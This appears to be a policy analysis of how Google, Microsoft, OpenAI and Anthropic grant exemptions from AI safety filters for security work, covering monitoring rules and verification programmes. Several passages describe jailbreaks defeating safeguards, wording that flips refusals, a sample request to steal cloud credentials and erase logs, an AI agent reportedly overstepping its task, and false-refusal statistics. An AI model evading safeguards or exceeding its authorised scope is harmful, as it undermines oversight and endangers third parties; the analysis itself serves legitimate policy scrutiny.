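Google still describes BLOCK_NONE as a restricted setting that some customers can't use, although anyone can choose OFF. Both settings let all answers through, but OFF doesn't send the customer any scores. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* recommends BLOCK_NONE for applications that do their own moderation. If the restriction still applies in practice, Google is withholding the more responsible option from some customers.

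Google's *Safety settings* now gives another reason for the default, "the model's inherent safety". This is plausible for ordinary use, since a better-trained model produces less for a filter to catch. But Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends the default settings for "workflows where no malicious input is expected" and warns that determined attackers may still get past the model's training. For user-facing applications, it recommends the configurable filters, which resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's refusals) because they work independently of the model.

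Developers of public chatbots should expect some malicious input. With the filters off by default, they have to know about the filters and turn them on, and those who have thought least about misuse are probably the least likely to do so. The Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) had already criticised the "almost nonexistent safety requirements" for businesses that build on AI companies' models, and the change in default left those businesses with even more responsibility for safety.

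### What customers can't turn off

Some protections apply whatever the customer chooses. On Vertex AI, fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, such as financial account numbers. Google also says that all Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and that no customer can disable them.

Google is less clear about how these built-in protections work. Its Vertex documentation lists fixed filters for child abuse material, personal information and copyrighted text, but none for weapons or hacking. Blocking requests about weapons and hacking may therefore depend largely on the model's trained refusals. This matters because Google says the model is easier to jailbreak than the separate filters. In the Gemini API, the service for individual developers, the filter that detects jailbreak attempts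 is off by default.

The model can also refuse when every configurable filter is off. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, the user TKR_Josh reported that Google's image model kept declining requests with stock phrases such as "Sorry, I am unable to help you with that." A reply suggested that a copyrighted image might have triggered the refusal.

Some approval rules also seem to remain for images and video. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a paying customer wrote that they needed to be on an allowlist to make a video from a picture of a person. Their free Google Cloud support plan did not let them file a technical request. This is one person's account, but it suggests that small customers may struggle even to find someone to ask.

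### Exemptions from monitoring

Google relaxed its filters but kept different monitoring rules for different customers. In October 2025, its documentation exempted invoiced customers from prompt logging. By April 2026, Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* no longer included that exemption. Logging now depends on the customer's contract. Customers on Google's standard online terms are subject to it, while those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt by default.

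The table shows the rules Google published in late 2026 for most of its own models and for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version whose name suggests it refuses fewer security requests.

| Customer's contract | Most Google models | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard online terms | Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and staff may read them | Google may store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and staff may read flagged prompts |
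| Master Agreement | No prompt logging by default | Google may store prompts and answers for up to 30 days in the customer's own environment, with no human review by default |

The row for Master Agreement customers contains a customer exemption, which the third test of refusal integrity covers. Google's software can still analyse their use of the cyber model for suspicious patterns, which gives some protection. But a person may need to read several requests together to tell whether a security firm is testing a client's network or breaking into somebody else's.

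Firms of any size can have legitimate reasons to keep their prompts private. Hospitals may send patient records, and law firms may send confidential documents. Until at least August 2026, customers on the standard terms could ask Google to exempt them from logging, but such requests no longer appear in the current rules for Google's own models. The storage limit for these customers has also risen, from 30 days in September 2025 to 90.

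Google applies a stricter rule to the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models it resells. It stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and the company that made the model must approve any exemption. So Google can monitor large customers when another company requires it to.

### Microsoft's managed customers

Microsoft sells AI models, including OpenAI's, through its cloud service Azure. Every customer can adjust the severity thresholds of the filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails. Customers need approval to turn a guardrail partly or fully off, and only those managed by a Microsoft account team or belonging to an eligible programme can apply.

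The same condition applies to customers that want to change or turn off abuse monitoring, which has a separate application form. A customer can apply for both exemptions, and with both it could use a model without the usual filters or later review. Microsoft says it may set stricter criteria for turning off monitoring on some advanced models.

Microsoft's rule is stricter on paper than Google's old billing rule, under which invoiced billing was enough to unlock BLOCK_NONE. Microsoft's managed customers still have to apply and meet further requirements. But a customer without managed status can't be approved, however good its reasons.

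Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, writes that his small startup handles sensitive material and that its filters were already on the loosest setting available without approval, which blocks only content rated high risk. In April 2026, a filter blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk. He removed everything that anyone might misread, and the filter blocked it again.

The company then applied for modified guardrails. Microsoft rejected the application, citing the company's status as an "Unmanaged" customer, and added that it was not accepting applications to become a managed one. Bell called this "a serious blocker" for a product that had taken a year to build. His account doesn't show how often Microsoft rejects such companies, or whether it would have approved this one on the merits.

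The best defence of Microsoft's rule is that checking an applicant costs money. If a proper review takes $1,000 of staff time, that is a small expense for an account that brings in $50,000 a year, but Microsoft would need two years to recover it from a startup that brings in $500 a year. An account team may also know what a customer is building and whom to call if something goes wrong.

This explains why Microsoft might prefer to review large customers, but not why it should exclude the others. It could charge applicants for the review or accept evidence from an outside auditor. Anthropic's security programme takes applications from individual researchers, so a provider can consider small customers. Small customers also don't always pose more risk. A large firm with filters off may be running a chatbot for a million strangers, while a startup like Bell's may only be processing its own clients'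 documents.

### How the rules do on the four tests

Google's billing route clearly fails the second test, which requires evidence of legitimate use, because a customer could qualify by its age and spending without explaining what it wanted to do. The allowlist may have done better if account teams asked the kind of questions on the Agents form. Microsoft's rule has a mixed result. Its application process allows a real check of purpose, but whether a customer gets that far depends on its commercial relationship with Microsoft. Account teams presumably handle the larger accounts, but Microsoft doesn't publish a spending figure for managed status, so it would be an overstatement to call the requirement a minimum spend.

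Microsoft does well on the first test, whether unapproved users still meet refusals. Bell's experience is evidence of that, even if the block was a mistake. Google's old rule did badly because AI Studio offered the same setting without approval. Google's later default extended the exemption to everybody, which would normally fail this test. However, the filters had been blocking descriptions of Paris, and many of the answers they caught were offensive rather than dangerous. Dropping a filter that mostly prevents embarrassment concedes much less than dropping one that blocks working exploits. The dangerous-content filter is the exception, and Google's announcement included no figures on how many more harmful answers would get through without it.

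Both companies do poorly on the third test, which is whether the provider monitors approved use. Google exempts Master Agreement customers by default, based on their contract rather than on what they do with the models. Microsoft at least requires an application, and rightly asks for more when the model is more capable. Neither company's rules include the obvious condition that customers who turn filters off must accept closer monitoring in return.

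The fourth test is whether safeguards loosened because customers threatened to leave. Brotis wrote that Google's approval rules had driven him to GPT-4o and Claude, and another user in the thread blamed blocks like these for the growing popularity of downloadable models. Google announced the new default alongside price cuts of more than half on Gemini 1.5 Pro, higher usage limits and models that refused less often. Dropping the filters was clearly part of an effort to win developers over.

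That doesn't prove that Google compromised on safety to keep its revenue, because the filters really were refusing harmless requests, and fixing this would also have pleased customers. The change mainly helped small developers, since large accounts could already turn the filters off. For these four filters, Google ended a privilege that had depended on spending, but did so by lowering the default for everyone instead of checking what each customer needed.

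## OpenAI's verified access for security work

OpenAI asks security professionals who want fewer refusals to prove who they are and to explain what they plan to do. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot in February 2026 and is now part of Daybreak, a range of cybersecurity products. Both small and large companies can apply, so in principle the programme avoids the main fault of Google's old billing rule.

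### From pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started the pilot when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. It acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that much of this work is dual-use, so it expected its classifiers to hinder some legitimate users. It designed the pilot to reduce that problem for trusted users, and those who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

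In April, OpenAI added higher levels of verification and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Some of its security partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was limiting its Mythos Preview model to a much smaller group. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters. At first, though, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

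In May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Customers now had three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals after verification, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI built Daybreak around the same three levels.

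In the August relaunch, the two verified levels became Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models, while Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newest of these, GPT‑6 Cyber, came out on 5 November and requires approval in addition to Red access.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had made its default safeguards much stricter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, its main July release, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI admitted that this would inconvenience some harmless users and let them retry their requests on a weaker model.

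This is fairly good evidence on the fourth test, whether safeguards loosen because customers threaten to leave. Google responded to complaints about its filters by removing the filters for everyone, while OpenAI responded to similar complaints by offering more permissive models to approved customers and tightening the default for everyone else.

A stricter default also makes an exemption more valuable, so OpenAI has an incentive to keep false refusals, as the economics of versioning predicts. When ChatGPT blocked a security request in May, the user saw an invitation to join the trusted access programme, and individuals now need a paid plan to join. The extra income is probably small, since most people who do security work for a living already pay for a plan.

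### One request at three levels

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds a suspicious program on a laptop. She asks the model what the program does and how to find copies of it on other machines.

With standard safeguards, she may well get an answer, but a classifier may block it. On GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject, which this one does. A slower model then rates how dangerous the answer is and blocks it if the risk is high. A summary of the program's behaviour would probably get through, but a working reconstruction of its code might not.

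If the hospital has Blue and the analyst turns it on, fewer of her requests should be blocked. OpenAI lists malware analysis as one of Blue's main uses, along with incident response and checking that patches work. But in May, OpenAI was still blocking verified users' requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

The analyst then learns that the program got in through a flaw in the hospital's web server, and wants to attack the live server the same way to check that the patch works. She would probably need Red for this. OpenAI published a similar example in May, using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused by default to write a demonstration exploit, but wrote one for a verified user. It then refused the same user's request to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack and tested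 it on a local copy.

The published request included nothing about who owned the website or whether the owner had agreed to the test. GPT-5.5-Cyber's help therefore depended on the account's approval and the customer's honesty about the target.

The analyst's choice of model matters as much as her access tier. The table gives OpenAI's rules as of late 2026.

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
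| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing customers only |
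| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue makes no difference to refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. The exception in the second row is for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. Other Blue users must choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with standard safeguards.

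OpenAI has a good safety reason to check users of GPT-6 Astra more strictly than users of weaker models. It rates Astra's cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in its risk framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

It is less clear why the same rule covers GPT-6.1 Terra, since Terra was the cheaper and less capable option in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI gives no reason in its help pages. It says it is working to reduce refusals for Astra under Blue, so part of the gap may be temporary.

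### Measuring refusals

With the August launch, OpenAI published results from an internal test of how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits, getting around a login and gaining extra privileges on a computer. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests by default and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level but did not give the number of requests.

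OpenAI intends its models to score low on this test when the general public uses them. For approved Red customers, the share of requests a model doesn't complete is closer to a false refusal rate, if the test resembles their authorised work. On that reading, GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete about 43% of legitimate advanced requests, even though OpenAI had vetted its users more strictly than anyone else. The figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber was 5%.

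Blue barely improves the score because it only removes the safeguards around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals remain, and they stop almost everything in this test. OpenAI had to train a different model to get past them. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four capability tests that OpenAI described and did worse on the other two, so a Red customer gains largely from fewer refusals rather than greater capability.

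Blue is mainly for everyday defensive work such as analysing malware, which this test was not designed to measure, so the 2.0% figure doesn't show that Blue is useless. A better test would send several hundred ordinary requests from security teams through the standard and Blue settings and count the refusals in each. OpenAI has measured something similar in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of the harmless requests in a test set, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 69.6% for GPT-5.4. The matching table for cyber training has no separate score for harmless requests, so it can't show how often the hospital analyst would be blocked by mistake.

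The 1.5% completion rate also doesn't show how well the safeguards resist determined attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found ways around GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see how the safeguards classified each attempt, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI worked to block the methods the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them. Unapproved users still meet refusals, as the first test requires, but skilled ones may get past them.

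Red allows some requests that would alarm most people. OpenAI published one example, a request for a Mac tool that bypasses password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Because cookies keep people logged in to websites, thieves can use them to take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a method, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

Such abilities can help defenders. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix. But once Red permits a request like the one for cookies, most of the protection has to come from vetting the customer and watching what they do.

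### Judging the content of a request

Some refusals depend on how a user words a request and have little to do with risk. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on two versions of one request that differed only in their opening words. Both asked the model to use a set of Amazon cloud credentials to find files that might contain passwords, download them, and delete the last day's activity logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other.

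Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, argue that providers should judge what a request would do instead of what the user claims to want. They asked security experts to write and rate a range of requests while ignoring stated intent. After several rounds of looking for cases where the ratings worked badly, they settled on five properties.

| Property | What it measures | Experts' rating of the cloud request |
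|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the model's answer requires | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Low |

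A provider can turn the ratings into a rule. For example, a strict rule could allow a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. This would rule out the cloud request no matter how the user introduced it.

The ratings can also separate requests that older systems treat alike. Linder and colleagues compared two questions about making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Three established systems for classifying attacks put both questions in the same category, but the experts rated the Cisco question as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users.

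The proposal has practical problems, most of which Linder and colleagues acknowledge. A provider would need software to rate millions of requests, and even experts disagree about how to rate some of them. Attackers can also split a job into small pieces that each look harmless, as they did in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Ignoring intent altogether would also discard useful evidence. A provider should refuse someone who announces that they are robbing a company, even though it shouldn't answer someone just because they claim to be the company's security consultant.

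The content of a request isn't enough to decide the hardest dual-use cases either. Linder and colleagues therefore suggest combining content ratings with verification, so that better-verified users can get help with riskier requests. Daybreak already works roughly like this, but its public descriptions sort requests by type of work, such as patch validation or red teaming (simulated attacks on an organisation), rather than by risk. If OpenAI published the highest risk rating that each tier allows, outsiders could check whether an exemption was based on risk or on revenue.

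### Applying and staying approved

Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, because OpenAI requires one that nobody can copy off the key. A user who turns off the extra account security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose access and must then verify their identity again.

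These rules protect exempt accounts well against thieves, since a stolen password is useless without the key. They do less to stop an approved person from misusing the account.

Any employee of a company can start an application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security expertise, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. When deciding, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours big security vendors, even if OpenAI ignores what they pay, because their products protect many other organisations.

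Honest applicants can also fail to get access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or API projects. Codex users must then turn on a setting that is off by default, and software that uses the API must mark its requests in a similar way. The hospital can therefore give its analyst access without relaxing safeguards for the billing department. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from a network address on an approved list, so a thief who stole the hospital's API key would find it hard to use from elsewhere.

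### Resale and the partner programme

OpenAI bans approved customers from reselling Daybreak, passing other people's requests through it or building it into anything that outside users can reach. The first test calls for a rule like this. A company that already uses OpenAI's models in a public product can still join, but it has to keep Daybreak in separate projects for internal work.

OpenAI makes an exception for security firms it approves as partners. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among them. Partners can use Blue or Red in their own products and services, including simulated attacks on clients' systems, but may not give clients access to the models themselves. OpenAI says the safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed scope for each test and human oversight, depending on the work.

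A consultant's work testing a client's network and reporting the results is easy to reconcile with the ban on resale. When a partner builds the model into a product, it is harder to tell what the client can do with it. In *Daybreak Defense Network*, OpenAI invites partners to embed the technology and gives examples such as Check Point, which uses OpenAI's cyber models in its security platform to work out which flaws attackers could really exploit. A scanner that runs fixed checks on the client's own systems gives the client very little of the partner's access, but if the client could type in any request, the partner would in effect be reselling the exemption.

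### Why individuals can't apply for Red

OpenAI says a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. But it offers Red only to approved business and enterprise organisations, so individuals cannot apply. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. The restriction matters more now because OpenAI relaxes the newest models' safeguards only under Red.

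An independent researcher can't apply for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, even after reporting fifty serious flaws to software makers, while a new employee at an approved bank could get them in the first week if the bank's administrator added that employee. OpenAI says some individuals have Red as an exception, but it doesn't say how it chose them.

There are safety reasons to prefer organisations over individuals. A company has assets to lose, and its administrators can remove an employee who breaks the rules. Account security is a weaker reason, because OpenAI's rules for individuals are strict. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory, every individual on Blue needs a physical key, whereas organisations on Red can use their own login system with multi-factor authentication.

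OpenAI has not published a minimum spend for Red, and a small firm can apply, which makes Red fairer than Microsoft's exemption for managed customers. But businesses usually bring in more money than individuals, so a rule that favours businesses tends to favour customers who bring in more revenue, whatever its purpose. Red does reasonably well on the second test, which requires approval to depend on evidence of legitimate use, but it would do better if individuals could submit such evidence too.

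Payment also matters after approval. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, which TrustList describes as well above the price of the general GPT-6 models. Red also has usage tiers based on spending. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* still lists the company's five old tiers, with limits from 500 to 15,000 requests a minute.

However, OpenAI subsidises some defenders who might not be able to pay. In September, it announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it was committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The programme may also win future customers, but it weakens the argument that OpenAI simply sells exemptions to whoever pays the most.

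### What approved users do with their access

OpenAI's help pages on Daybreak and its announcements from February, May and August 2026 don't give the approval rate, the number of customers who have lost access for misuse, or any information on whether approved users have caused harm. Without this information, an outsider can't tell a careful review from one that accepts nearly every company.

OpenAI has disclosed one technical problem in its verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but did not say how many accounts were involved, or whether the problem had let in people who should have failed verification.

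The programme does better on the third test, monitoring approved use, at least in its written rules. OpenAI keeps monitoring approved users and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. It can tighten the safeguards on a suspicious account or suspend it. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, which customers have to arrange separately.

Even good monitoring may not reveal whether a customer has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI requires approved users to work only on systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test, and it relies partly on their legal declarations.

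An honest customer's AI agent may also go further than the customer wanted. GPT-5.6 rarely did this in OpenAI's coding tests, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6-Cyber came out, OpenAI was still investigating how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. The company has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set for each job. That should help when an agent strays, but a dishonest customer can list somebody else's server as part of the job.

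## Anthropic's Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but a weaker model answers when Fable's classifiers flag a request. Approved customers get Mythos, with some of those classifiers switched off. OpenAI instead trained separate models to give approved customers much more help with security work.

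### Project Glasswing

The split grew out of Project Glasswing, which gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations in April. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company wanted them to find and fix flaws in critical software before criminals had models of similar ability. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reports that those three companies were among the first to get access. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the project began with about 50 participants and added 150 in June, including power, water and healthcare companies.

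Giving defenders a head start made sense. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. A hospital that takes a week to install a patch would be exposed for most of that week if attackers had the same model.

However, Anthropic was also choosing which companies got an advantage over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that success in cybersecurity used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. In June, Anthropic was still adding partners periodically. It planned to let organisations apply "in a more systematic manner", but had not yet done so.

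Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all early participants, also sell Claude through their cloud services, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to include them. But much of the world relies on their software, and a company that cared only about safety would probably have chosen them too. The water companies probably spend much less on AI, so their inclusion is better evidence that Anthropic was thinking about risk.

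### What Fable passes to a weaker model

Fable 5's classifiers covered three areas at launch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable notified the user of the switch. Anthropic called this "a far better experience" than an outright refusal. That is true for a programmer whose harmless question is flagged, because Opus can probably answer it, but less so for a security tester whose work is beyond Opus's abilities.

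In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That average can hide large differences between users. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology, and the classifiers interrupt all of these and 20 others. The overall rate would be only 4%, but everyone who asked about biology would have been interrupted. Fable 5 came close to this at launch, when it passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

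The 5% figure also combines correct blocks with false refusals. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests, but it didn't estimate how often.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable was tested with its safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks they flagged, which probably explains most of the gap.

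Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards in the same release. It told users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure whether the classifiers became more or less accurate on the requests that Anthropic still wants to block.

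Fable 5.1 still sends Opus models requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs, which computers can run but people can't easily read. Blocking the scans makes sense because developers have the readable source code of their own products, while people attacking commercial software often have only the compiled version. It does little to protect open-source software, whose source code is available to everyone.

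### How well the safeguards resisted attack

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the company and outside testers tried to get past the model's safeguards. The table gives Anthropic's published results. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Fable made no progress |
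| Public bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Outside testers working on long tasks | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute, brief initial test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 known jailbreaks | Fable complied with none |
| Automated attacker with up to 400 turns, on mostly simple tasks | More resistant than Anthropic's earlier public models |

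The single-request result is good evidence on the first test of refusal integrity, which is whether unapproved users are still refused. It is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who rarely give up after one message. The UK institute's progress is more worrying because the institute had so little time. Amazon's researchers got past the cyber safeguards within weeks of the launch.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This is one reason it requires most customers to let it keep their Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days.

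### The same price for both

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so approved customers paid nothing extra to have safeguards lifted. Anthropic described these prices as less than half those of Mythos Preview, which must have cost more than $20 for input and $100 for output.

For example, a security scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $150 on either new model, compared with more than $300 on Mythos Preview. A Glasswing partner that upgraded paid less than half as much for a model that was at least comparable in most cases.

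Versioning predicts a higher price for Mythos than for Fable, and OpenAI does charge more for GPT-6 Cyber, although that is also a different model. Anthropic may have wanted to get Mythos to defenders quickly, or to avoid looking as if it had added safeguards in order to sell their removal.

Equal pricing weakens Anthropic's incentive to keep false refusals. If Fable wrongly blocks a security team and the team moves to Mythos, Anthropic earns no more per token. Subscriptions work similarly, since Mythos follows the same usage rules as Fable. Pro subscribers must buy extra credits to use Mythos, while Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos combined.

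Anthropic still makes money from the general release. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, according to Axios. In September, Anthropic kept basic token prices the same but cut what it charges for text the model has already processed, which made Fable 5.1 about 25% cheaper than Fable 5 for typical work.

### The Cyber Verification Program

In April, security professionals whose work kept getting blocked could ask Anthropic to adjust the safeguards through its *Cyber Use Case* form. By mid-year, the form had become what Anthropic called "a free application-based program", which covered only its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos to this Cyber Verification Program and divided it into three levels. The table gives Anthropic's rules.

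| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Eligible plans | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API |
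| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals who apply for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details. Both must describe their security work. Organisations must also declare that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key can be used. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

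Red Team Access requires stronger evidence. A security firm can apply if it has a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also publish information about its services and provide a recent test report, contract or client reference, with confidential details removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

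Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test these systems and must list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review every application together. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid, since the lowest level of access covers most of its defensive work.

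A firm that applies for a higher level can use a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. This helps honest applicants, but it also lets dishonest ones try again with better paperwork. Anthropic's review is only partly independent because it relies on declarations for some of its conditions, including background checks on staff.

### Why applicants need a paid account

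Anthropic excludes free accounts from the programme but doesn't give a reason in its published rules. Payment can help trace misusers and deter casual ones, but the programme's identity check probably does both better.

Cost is a more convincing explanation for the requirement, because Mythos is expensive to run and reviewing applications takes staff time. The requirement also costs most applicants very little, since an individual with a Pro subscription or a funded API account can apply. It could still exclude some volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security may help a few of them, but it gives credits to organisations.

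Anthropic has a stronger safety reason to require an Enterprise or API account for the higher levels. An Enterprise administrator can limit access to particular roles, and an API administrator can limit it to particular workspaces, each with its own users. On the Team plan, approval applies to everyone. If Anthropic offered Red Team Access on that plan, a company's sales staff would get the same help with exploits as its testers.

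The requirement may also bring in revenue by moving some firms from Team to Enterprise. But those firms can choose the API instead, where customers pay for what they use, so a five-person testing firm could qualify without an expensive contract.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't let individuals apply for its higher levels. But an independent researcher could apply for Red Team Access after registering a company and getting a CVE credit in its name, although neither step makes that person safer to give access to. Anthropic could also hold the company responsible, but a company with one employee and no assets isn't much of a guarantee.

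The programme does well on the second test, which requires approval to depend on evidence of legitimate use. Anthropic states publicly what evidence it wants, accepts small firms and sets no minimum spend. It has not said how many applications it approves or rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether a large customer with weak evidence would get the same answer as a small one.

### How approved access could reach other people

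The first test also covers whether an exemption stays with the people Anthropic approved. For API customers with one of the two higher levels, every administrator counts towards the user limit, even if they never use the model. If the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose special access until it is back within the limit. These rules give administrators a good reason to keep the list short.

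Team plans are a weak point. Suppose a company has 100 people on its plan, and five of them do security work. If Anthropic approves the company for Defense Access, the other 95 also get fewer refusals, although nobody has checked whether they need the access. The damage they could do is limited, because Defense Access doesn't cover exploit writing, but it would be safer to let Team administrators choose who gets access.

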